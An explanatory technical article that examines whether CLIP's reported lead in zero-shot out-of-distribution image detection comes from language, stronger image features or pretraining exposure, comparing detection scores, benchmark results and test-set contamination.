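# Does web-scale pretraining explain CLIP's zero-shot advantage in out-of-distribution detection?

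## How do CLIP and vision-only detectors decide that an image is an outlier?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning system has to handle. A classifier of dog breeds assigns a breed to any photograph, even one of a boat, and may do so with high confidence. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags the boat so that a person or another system can deal with it. Errors are more serious in driving and medicine. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that should alert its driver to an unidentified obstacle instead of labelling it as an ordinary object.

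Researchers long built outlier detectors on vision models trained on labelled images of the task's own classes. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and can measure how well an image fits a phrase. A detector built on CLIP needs only the class names, and it flags an image as a possible outlier if none of the names fits it well. Such detectors often beat those that start from models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. Proposed explanations involve differences in what the detectors compute and what they need to compute it.

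### The task and its two metrics

Each task has a list of classes. Images of those classes are in-distribution (ID), and all other images are outliers. The detector computes a score S(x) for each image x, which should be higher for ID images than for outliers. It accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. Practitioners usually set λ so that 95% of ID images pass.

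This definition refers to the task and not to what the model has seen before, which is a fairly recent change. *OpenOOD* (2022), which presents a benchmark suite for the field, still describes the aim as finding test samples from a distribution different from the training distribution. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, argue that the older wording no longer works for CLIP, whose pretraining covers so much that an outlier need have no relation to the limits of its knowledge. With CLIP, an outlier is an image that matches none of the class names the user supplies. A photograph of a wolf is therefore an outlier for a task about dog breeds even if CLIP's pretraining data contain thousands of wolves. (Whether "zero-shot" is a fair word for detecting it is a matter of dispute.)

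Two metrics, AUROC and FPR95, recur throughout the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn outlier (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

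AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On ImageNet-1k, one CLIP-based detector has an average AUROC of about 91% but an FPR95 of about 43%, so it accepts more than four in ten outliers. Neither metric depends on how common outliers are. If 100 of 10,000 images are outliers and FPR95 is 40%, the detector catches 60 outliers but also rejects 495 ordinary images, so most of its rejections are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, because AUROC is not ideal when there are far more ordinary images than outliers, or the reverse. Most comparisons of CLIP with vision-only models still use AUROC and FPR95.

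Both metrics depend only on how the scores rank the images, so transforming a score without changing the ranking affects neither metric.

### Outliers near the ID classes and outliers far from them

Some outliers are harder to detect than others. A wolf, for example, is harder to tell from a dog than a boat is. *OpenOOD* divides outliers into near and far by how they differ from the ID images. Near outliers differ only in meaning, while far outliers also differ obviously in style or domain. When the small CIFAR-10 dataset is ID, the near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small photographs of objects, and the far outliers include handwritten digits and textures.

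The distinction between near and far outliers is less clear when ImageNet-1k supplies the ID classes, because few things are clearly remote from all thousand of its diverse categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an updated version of the benchmark, acknowledges that label meanings alone do not determine the split there. Its near group consists of SSB-hard, which samples semantically similar classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, a manually curated set of difficult images. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the ImageNet split follows how hard the outliers are to detect rather than strict semantic similarity. Whether a dataset counts as near therefore depends partly on which detectors existed when the benchmark was designed.

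Much of the evidence about CLIP comes from an older suite that uses ImageNet-1k as ID and subsets of iNaturalist (photographs of living things), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures as the four standard outlier sets. Miyai and colleagues consider these outliers semantically far from ImageNet and therefore perhaps easy, but Li and colleagues count iNaturalist as near. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about the suite. It reports that an image in Places duplicates one in ImageNet, and that a threshold on maximum cosine similarity that keeps 95% of ImageNet images also accepts between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposed outliers. This probe shows that an image labeled as an outlier can look very much like an ID image, though, as the paper notes, it does not measure how many test images are mislabeled.

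Harder tests take both the ID classes and the outliers from ImageNet. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty similar ones as outliers, with pairs such as dog and wolf.

### How CLIP learns to match images with text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder, a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer depending on the version, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder, a Transformer like those used in language models, turns text into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity compares a picture's embedding with a phrase's, and is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

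Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together from scratch. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 image-caption pairs and computes the cosine s_ij between every image i and every caption j. Only N of these N × N combinations are real pairs. For image i the loss is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

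The fraction in brackets is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The loss is small when the true caption's share is close to one, which leaves little for the 32,767 other captions. A second loss does the same for each caption, comparing its own image with the other images in the batch, and the final loss averages the two. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers those of the roughly 1.07 billion wrong pairs in each batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the shares. Training also adjusts τ, starting from 0.07, and a cap prevents the cosines from being multiplied by more than 100.

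Adding the same constant to every cosine would leave CLIP's contrastive loss unchanged, because the loss depends on how far the true caption's cosine exceeds those of the alternatives, not on its absolute value. The detectors' behaviour reflects this property.

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to write each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing that baseline's objective with the matching task improved efficiency another fourfold. They chose matching for its efficiency, and the shared space of images and text was a by-product.

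The training data matter as much as the loss. Radford and colleagues searched the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They then added common two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the search deliberately covered the names of those classes, along with many other things. The query list does not show which images they found.

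After training, CLIP can classify images for a new task without any training examples for that task. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, called the class's text prototype. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. This way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard vision model, on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

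### Five scores

Li and colleagues describe two families of detector. Vision-only detectors compute a score from the image, the ID classes and an image encoder, while image-text detectors also use a text encoder. Of the five scores that matter most here, only the last uses text.

The oldest is maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. A trained classifier outputs one raw number, or logit, f_c(x) for each class c, and the score is the largest share after the softmax:

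MSP(x) = max_c exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

A classifier is expected to spread its probability more evenly across its classes when an image fits none of them. The highest class probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

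Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the same logits and skip the division. Their score is the negative of a quantity called free energy:

−E(x) = T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x) / T)

Here T is again a temperature. The result is close to the largest logit, so it is high when at least one class has a large logit. Liu and colleagues show that the softmax discards the absolute size of the largest logit. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (at T = 1) equals the energy score of the same logits after subtracting the largest of them, with the sign reversed. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gives an ID image a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset 0.99. The energy scores of the two images are 11.19 and 7.11.

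Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turn from the classifier's outputs to the features z beneath them. They treat the ID images of each class as a cloud with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around a class mean μ_c, and they assume that all the clouds share one covariance matrix C, which records how far features spread in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest cloud, in units of that spread:

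M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance from an image to a class mean gives less weight to differences along directions in which in-distribution (ID) images vary more. Computing the class means requires labeled ID images.

The Gaussian assumption is a weak point. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class in a trained network and found that they did not follow a normal distribution. Their alternative assumes no shape at all. It scales every feature vector to length one, stores the vectors of the ID training images and measures how far the test image lies from its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

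KNN(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

The nearest-neighbour experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The score ignores labels, although the encoders were trained on labelled ID images. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score averaged an FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score. Training the network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11.07%. A distance score is limited by the quality of the features it uses, so the quality of CLIP's image encoder is a serious candidate explanation for its advantage.

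Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the image-text score of Ming and colleagues. They take s_c to be the cosine between the image and the text prototype of class c, and compute

MCM(x) = max_c exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

with the temperature τ set to 1 in nearly all their experiments. The formula has the same form as the maximum softmax probability, but cosines with class names stand where the classifier's logits stood. An ID image should match one name better than the rest, and an outlier should match all the names about equally badly. Some later image-text detectors also supply names of things that are not ID classes, for instance words from WordNet; MCM uses the ID names and nothing else.

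Before comparing any two of these scores one has to ask what each of them consumes.

| Score | ID class names | ID images | ID labels | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | To train the classifier | To train the classifier | Yes |
| Energy | No | To train the classifier | To train the classifier | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Yes, for class means and covariance | Yes | No, an encoder is enough |
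| k-nearest-neighbour distance | No | Yes, as a stored reference set | No | No, an encoder is enough |
| MCM | Yes | No | No | No, text prototypes replace it |

The table describes the scores but does not specify an encoder. CLIP's image encoder can supply the features for the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score. It can also be used with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on an encoder's frozen features, which is how Ming and colleagues computed the softmax and energy baselines on CLIP. Such a detector is vision-only here because it uses no text, even though its encoder learned from captions. Researchers can therefore test the effect of the score by holding the encoder fixed, and the effect of the encoder by holding the score fixed.

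MCM is the only "zero-shot" score in the table, since it uses the ID class names and no ID images. Choosing its threshold λ is a small exception, because that requires ID data. Ming and colleagues set λ so that a high fraction of ID data, such as 95%, scores above it, which a user with only class names can't do. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold.

### A worked example of MCM

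Suppose a task has three ID classes, dog, cat and horse, with τ = 1 and invented cosines. A photograph of a dog has cosines of 0.26 with "dog", 0.18 with "cat" and 0.18 with "horse". The exponentials are 1.297, 1.197 and 1.197, so the score is 1.297 / 3.691 = 0.351. A photograph of a goat, which is an outlier, has cosines of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 in the same order. Its exponentials add up to 3.852, so its score is 1.297 / 3.852 = 0.337.

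The largest cosine is 0.26 for both images, so a detector that used only the best match could not separate them. MCM scores the dog higher because "dog" stands out from the other names, whereas the goat resembles all three animals about equally. With three classes the score cannot fall below 1/3, and at this temperature both scores are only slightly above that minimum. They are close together, but a threshold of, say, 0.345 classifies both images correctly.

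De la Jara and colleagues give the general rule behind the example. When the temperature is large compared with the range of the cosines, and K is the number of classes,

MCM(x) ≈ 1/K + (largest cosine − mean cosine) / (K · τ)

For the dog this gives 0.333 + 0.053 / 3 = 0.351, and for the goat 0.333 + 0.010 / 3 = 0.337. Both agree with the exact values to three decimals. Sharpness is the difference between the best match and the average match, and level is the absolute strength of the best match. The MCM score depends on sharpness but not on level.

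A third invented image, a crude sketch of a wolf, shows the drawback. Its cosines are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, each 0.10 lower than the dog photograph's.

| Invented image | Cosines with dog, cat, horse | Largest cosine | MCM | Energy score on the cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph (ID) | 0.26, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.351 | 1.306 |
| Goat photograph (outlier) | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.337 | 1.349 |
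| Wolf sketch (outlier) | 0.16, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.351 | 1.206 |

MCM gives the sketch the same score as the dog, although the sketch matches every name poorly. The energy score, applied here directly to the cosines, puts the sketch well below the dog but ranks the goat above the dog, so neither formula is right for all three images. De la Jara and colleagues found both situations in real data. With ImageNet as ID, most of the separation between ID images and outliers comes from sharpness. With CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, level separates them almost perfectly, and MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, against 2% for a score equal to the largest logit.

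Liu and colleagues advise against the softmax and Ming and colleagues recommend it because they work with models trained in different ways. A classifier trained on fixed labels learns to push the correct logit far above the others, and the softmax then pushes the top score towards 1 for almost any image. CLIP's cosines instead fall within a narrow band. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with iNaturalist images as outliers, Ming and colleagues found that applying the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with using the largest cosine alone. They also proved that, if an outlier's cosines are nearly uniform across the classes, any temperature above a certain bound does at least as well as no softmax; they estimated the bound at about 0.65 in this case. They describe the softmax as magnifying the gap between ID images and outliers, but magnification alone could not improve either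 metric, since both depend only on how the images are ranked. The approximation of De la Jara and colleagues explains the improvement, because in it the softmax subtracts the average match, which changes the ranking.

The temperature τ determines how much the other names affect the score. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training permits, the score depends mainly on the gap between the best-matching name and the runner-up. The dog photograph then scores 0.999 and the goat 0.665. At τ = 1, the score depends on the gap between the best-matching name and the average.

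### Three explanations and three kinds of exposure

We can't tell from the formulas alone why CLIP does well, because an image-text detector differs from a typical ImageNet detector in its reference points, its encoder and its pretraining data all at once. There are three competing explanations. The language explanation is that training against captions arranges images by meaning, so class names provide better reference points than ID images do. The feature explanation is that CLIP's image encoder is stronger because it learned from far more, and more varied, images, so it would help any detector, with or without text. The exposure explanation is that the pretraining data already contained the concepts that benchmarks later use as outliers, so detection would mean telling familiar things apart.

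In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) favour the first of these explanations, attributing CLIP's advantage over image-only methods to the semantic space it learns from image-text pairs. Their detectors add prompts for outliers, such as "an unrelated object", to the ID class names, so their evidence comes from methods that use language more extensively than MCM does. The explanations are also compatible. Captions may have made the image encoder stronger, and a larger web collection brings both better features and more exposure.

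"Exposure" covers three situations that are easy to confuse. In the earlier dog-breed task, for example, the outlier could be a particular photograph of a wolf.

- Image overlap means that the pretraining data contain that very photograph, or a near-copy of it.
- Concept exposure means that the data contain other images of wolves, with or without the word "wolf" in the caption.
- Domain exposure means that the data contain images of the same style or kind, in this case ordinary wildlife photographs. For other outliers the relevant kind might be sketches or X-rays.

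Removing duplicates from the pretraining data addresses image overlap but leaves thousands of other images of wolves. A model shown a sketch of a wolf might have had concept exposure through photographs but very little domain exposure. With an X-ray of a rare bone disease, it could have had domain exposure through other X-rays but very little exposure to the disease itself. De la Jara and colleagues found a duplicate between Places and ImageNet, but this is a separate problem from all three kinds of exposure because it lies between the ID set and an outlier set, and it would mislead a detector whatever its pretraining.

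## How large is CLIP's reported advantage over ImageNet-trained detectors?

With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data and the standard four outlier sets, CLIP's reported lead over ImageNet-trained detectors ranges from less than one point of average AUROC to almost five. Ming and colleagues report the smallest lead, from comparing the CLIP detector MCM with detectors fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Lee and colleagues report the largest, for a CLIP detector that uses extra prompts and is compared with simpler detectors. On a newer test set, whose creators checked every image by hand, zero-shot CLIP does worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

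### Results on each outlier set

Ming and colleagues compare against three baselines. One is MOS, which Huang and Li published in 2021 for tasks with very many classes. It runs on BiT, a convolutional network from Google. The others are two sizes of Vision Transformer, ViT-B and ViT-L, fine-tuned in full as Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2021.

Lee and colleagues applied four scores to a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet-1k. The scores were the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the largest logit, and ODIN, which slightly changes the image's pixels to raise the classifier's confidence and then computes a softmax at a temperature of 1,000.

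The table gives AUROC in percent, with the averages as printed. For each of Lee and colleagues' classifiers, it shows the detection score with the best average.

| Study | Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | MCM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 94.61 | 92.57 | 89.77 | 86.11 | 90.77 |
| | MCM, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.95 | 94.14 | 92.00 | 84.88 | 91.49 |
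| | MOS, BiT | 98.15 | 92.01 | 89.06 | 81.23 | 90.11 |
| | Fine-tuned ViT-B | 96.64 | 86.37 | 85.24 | 84.77 | 88.25 |
| | Fine-tuned ViT-L | 96.51 | 87.32 | 86.48 | 85.54 | 88.96 |
| Lee and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, extra prompts | 95.26 | 91.32 | 88.92 | 90.85 | 91.58 |
| | CLIP ViT-B/16, extra prompts | 95.46 | 93.40 | 93.18 | 88.48 | 92.62 |
| | ResNet-50, largest logit | 91.94 | 87.36 | 84.09 | 87.56 | 87.81 |
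| | ViT-B/16, softmax | 89.56 | 83.72 | 82.51 | 81.00 | 83.34 |

MCM beats the fine-tuned Vision Transformers by about 2.5 points at either size. Its average lead over MOS is only 0.7 points with the smaller CLIP model and 1.4 with the larger, and the gap varies widely between outlier sets. MOS is 3.5 points better than the smaller CLIP model on iNaturalist and 4.9 points worse on Textures. Without Textures, MOS would average 93.1% and the smaller CLIP model 92.3%.

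CLIP's lead looks even smaller when measured by FPR95. MOS wrongly accepts 39.97% of outliers on average, compared with 42.74% for MCM on CLIP ViT-B/16 and 38.17% for MCM on ViT-L/14. On iNaturalist, MOS accepts 9.28%, while the two CLIP models accept 30.91% and 28.38%. When Ming and colleagues averaged five phrasings of each class name, ViT-L/14's average FPR95 fell from 38.17% to 35.23%, more than its 1.8-point lead over MOS.

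Ming and colleagues stress that MCM performs about as well as these detectors without any ID images, and their results support that. The results give much weaker support to the idea that CLIP is a better detector. *GL-MCM* (2023), which extends MCM, reports 90.97% for a nearest-neighbour detector fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, 0.2 points above MCM. That detector probably starts from CLIP's own image encoder, so the comparison mainly shows what ID training images can add.

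CLIP's lead is clearer in Lee and colleagues' results, but it also depends on the outlier set. Their CLIP ViT-B/16 beats the best ImageNet-trained baseline, ResNet-50 with the largest logit, by 9.1 points on Places, 6.0 on SUN and 3.5 on iNaturalist. On Textures the gap is only 0.9 points, and ODIN on the ResNet-50 accepts slightly fewer outliers than CLIP (47.00% against 47.38%). Lee and colleagues note that the Textures images lie close to ImageNet's in a two-dimensional projection of CLIP's embeddings. The lead of CLIP's ResNet-50 varies less, from 3.3 to 4.8 points across the outlier sets.

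Some of this lead comes from the extra outlier prompts. With K class names and M of these prompts, the score becomes

S(x) = max_{c ≤ K} exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_{j ≤ K+M} exp(s_j / τ)

The numerator still uses only ID class names, but the denominator sums over both lists, so an image that resembles the outlier phrases gets a lower score. They set M equal to K, which adds 1,000 prompts for ImageNet-1k. Ming and colleagues used the same encoder and temperature without these prompts and got 90.77% instead of 92.62%. From 90.77%, the lead over Lee and colleagues' best baseline is about three points instead of almost five. This estimate combines runs from two papers, so small differences in set-up may affect it.

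### Wrong averages and an inequality that proves little

In Lee and colleagues' table, the average AUROC is off by more than rounding can explain in seven of the eight vision-only rows, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while the averages in both CLIP rows are correct. For example, the softmax score on ResNet-50 has AUROCs of 87.77, 79.67, 80.37 and 78.59, which average 81.60, but the table prints 83.10. The energy row for ResNet-50 repeats its Textures value, 86.65, as its average, which looks like a copying error.

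The errors do not change the main result. After recomputation, ResNet-50 scored by its largest logit is still the best baseline, at 87.74%, and CLIP's lead grows slightly, to 4.9 points.

The general argument that Lee and colleagues build on the table has a more serious problem. They call it Insight 2, and it says that, for a measure D of detection performance,

D(image-text) ≥ min{ D(image only), D(text only) }

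They add that a text-only system has almost no information about the image, so its performance is near zero. From this they infer that image-text detectors generally do at least as well as image-only ones.

The inequality does not show that image-text detectors are superior, because it only requires them to beat the weaker of the image-only and text-only systems. A text-only system ignores the image and gives every image the same score, so its AUROC is 50%. If the image-only system has an AUROC of 95%, an image-text detector with 60% would satisfy the inequality and still be far worse than the image-only system. To support the claim of superiority, the inequality would need a maximum in place of the minimum. The remaining evidence is the table, which shows CLIP ahead of four scores on two classifiers.

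All four of those scores work on the classifier's outputs, so the comparison leaves out the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances and every other score that uses the features directly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested eleven kinds of score on a wide range of ImageNet classifiers and found that the best score used the features for every model but one. Their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, had an AUROC of 81.5% with the largest logit and 85.5% with a score that applies MCM's formula to class means from the classifier instead of text prototypes. This four-point gain is close to the size of CLIP's whole lead, but they measured it on a different test set, so it may not carry over to the four standard test sets.

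### ImageNet objects inside the outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used outlier sets for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes. Not counting unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. They give no figure for SUN, which, like Places, consists of scenes. Unlike the similarity probe of de la Jara and colleagues, this audit counts actual ImageNet objects.

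ImageNet objects can get into an outlier set in two ways. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the category doesn't overlap, but individual photographs contain ImageNet objects, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture labeled "striped".

Such images penalise good detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A Vision Transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepts the image with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a Vision Transformer improved by 19.6% with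 the softmax score and by 26.3% with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore raised the error rates and hidden part of the difference between the scores.

In the audit sample, 59.5% of Places images contained an ImageNet object. If a detector treated all such images like ordinary ImageNet photographs, then at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it would accept about 0.95 × 59.5% = 57% of the Places set. MCM on CLIP ViT-L/14 has an FPR95 of 35.42% there, and MOS has 49.54%. If the audit sample is representative, CLIP must have rejected at least four in ten of the Places images that contain an ImageNet object, and each rejection counted as a success on the benchmark. Many of these objects are probably small or in the background, so rejecting the images may be reasonable in practice. Still, Lee and colleagues found CLIP's largest lead on Places, where a low error rate does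 not clearly mean better detection.

### CLIP falls behind on a cleaned test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), which *OpenOOD v1.5* later placed in its near group. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and more than half of the classes are species from iNaturalist. The team inspected every image and discarded any that showed an ImageNet object or that they were unsure about. They deliberately included many classes that are close to ImageNet's. Classifiers confuse the Galápagos fur seal with the ImageNet class "sea lion", for example, and the doughnut with "bagel". Researchers have since built other hand-checked sets, including ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

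The next table shows results on NINCO, averaged over its 64 classes. For each vision-only model it uses the score with the lowest FPR95.

| Model | Extra pretraining data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | 400 million web pairs | MCM | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 400 million web pairs | MCM | 79.8 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50 | None | MCM formula with class means | 62.1 | 85.5 |
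| BiT-s | None | Relative Mahalanobis | 64.1 | 84.9 |
| BiT-m | ImageNet-21k | ViM | 40.7 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B | None | Relative Mahalanobis | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 95.0 |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID images, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that varies little across ID images. ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1k is drawn, has 21,843 classes.

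On NINCO, the larger CLIP model trails a plain ResNet-50 by 4.4 points of AUROC and the best Vision Transformer by almost 14. The comparison somewhat favors the vision-only models, because it uses the best of eleven scores for each. With the basic softmax score, the ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 81.5% and an FPR95 of 72.4%, roughly level with the larger CLIP model, whereas CLIP has a large lead on the standard four sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP is "not competitive" with ImageNet-1k classifiers on NINCO, although it does well on their synthetic tests, such as plain black or white images.

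Cleaning cannot be the only reason for the reversal, because NINCO also contains harder outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on cleaned samples of eleven older sets varied but broadly resembled those on NINCO. MCM may be weak on outliers that differ from an ID class only in fine detail, as its poor results against MOS on the iNaturalist plants also suggest.

Rankings among vision-only detectors also change with the test set. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViM was the best score on the older sets. On NINCO, Mahalanobis was best, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. With the softmax score, Vision Transformers pretrained as part of CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet led on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO.

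The training loss can also change how detection scores rank. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han used CIFAR-100 as ID and found that ODIN beat the energy score by 2.4 points of average AUROC on a network trained with the usual classification loss. With a loss designed for rejecting unknown classes, ODIN trailed by 5.9 points. Such choices can reverse a lead of one or two points over a single baseline on four outlier sets.

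### What differs besides language

Even where the lead is real, the two comparisons cannot attribute it to language alone. The table lists what else differs.

| Detectors | Pretraining | Training on ImageNet-1k images | Encoder | Text at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (Ming and colleagues) | 400 million web pairs | None | CLIP ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 | 1,000 class names |
| CLIP (Lee and colleagues) | 400 million web pairs | None | CLIP ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 class names, 1,000 outlier prompts |
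| MOS and fine-tuned ViTs (Ming and colleagues) | Not named in the main text | Fine-tuning | BiT, ViT-B, ViT-L | None |
| Baselines (Lee and colleagues) | ImageNet-1k only | Full training | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | None |

CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as Lee and colleagues' baselines, and its images were far more varied. But the baselines had the advantage of training on in-distribution (ID) images, which were labelled photographs of exactly the classes they have to recognise.

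CLIP's lead depends on the encoder: by recomputed averages, it is 8.4 points between the two ViT-B/16 models and 3.9 points between the two ResNet-50s. Lee and colleagues' ViT-B/16 does worse than their ResNet-50 when both are trained on ImageNet-1k alone, while CLIP's ViT-B/16 does better than CLIP's ResNet-50. The larger lead may reflect the weakness of a Vision Transformer trained on a relatively small dataset as much as the strength of CLIP.

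Ming and colleagues' main text names the baselines' architectures, BiT and ViT, but not their pretraining data, which could matter a great deal. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested BiT-s, which had no extra pretraining, and BiT-m, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The two models' best AUROCs on NINCO differ by 7.3 points, about five times the larger CLIP model's lead over MOS. If MOS ran on a model like BiT-s, Ming and colleagues compared web-scale pretraining with training on 1.28 million images. If it ran on a model like BiT-m, MOS had already benefited from pretraining on a much broader collection, and a small lead for CLIP would be more impressive.

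Neither study includes a vision-only encoder pretrained on web-scale data, such as Meta's DINOv2, which would separate the effect of the data from that of the captions. The softmax and energy baselines that Ming and colleagues computed on CLIP's own image encoder test the text encoder's contribution more directly.

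## Does the text encoder add anything when the image encoder is the same?

Ming and colleagues computed several vision-only scores from CLIP's own image features, so MCM and these scores use the same image encoder. On ImageNet-1k, MCM beats two of them by wide margins and loses narrowly to a third, which needs labelled ID images. Later studies found better ways to use CLIP's image features, and most of MCM's lead in accuracy disappears against these methods. MCM still has the practical advantage of needing no ID images.

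### What a shared image encoder holds constant

Two detectors that share a frozen image encoder also share its architecture and everything it learned from web data. If CLIP's pretraining data included thousands of photographs of wolves, both detectors benefit. They differ in their reference points and in how much information they get about the task. MCM gets 1,000 class names, while a linear probe on ImageNet-1k can learn from 1.28 million labelled photographs.

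Comparing scores on the same image encoder isolates the effect of using text at test time, but not the effect of language during training. If a vision-only score on CLIP features equals MCM, the class names are unnecessary at test time, but the features may still be good because the image encoder learned by matching pictures with captions. Settling this question would require an encoder trained on similar images without captions.

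The text encoder cannot restore information that the image embedding lacks. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) invisibly altered outlier images so that their embeddings moved towards that of a random ID image. With CIFAR-100 as ID and a very large CLIP model, AUROC fell to chance level, from 87.6% to 50.3% for a nearest-neighbour score and from 94.2% to 49.5% for their version of MCM.

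### Five scores on one encoder

The table shows average AUROC on the four standard outlier sets, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset. "Largest cosine" is MCM without the softmax. Ming and colleagues give the Mahalanobis and largest-cosine results only for the smaller model.

| Score | Compares the image with | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means of ID images | 73.14 | – |
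| Linear probe, softmax | Classifier trained on ID images | 82.04 | 85.68 |
| Largest cosine | Class names | 83.59 | – |
| MCM | Class names | 90.77 | 91.49 |
| Linear probe, energy | Classifier trained on ID images | 92.26 | 93.50 |

The energy score on the linear probe leads MCM by 1.5 points of AUROC with ViT-B/16 and 2.0 with ViT-L/14. Its lead in FPR95 is larger. It accepts 35.92% of outliers with ViT-B/16, against 42.74% for MCM, and 29.42% with ViT-L/14, against 38.17%. The energy score is ahead on every outlier set except SUN with ViT-L/14, where MCM leads by 0.3 points of AUROC.

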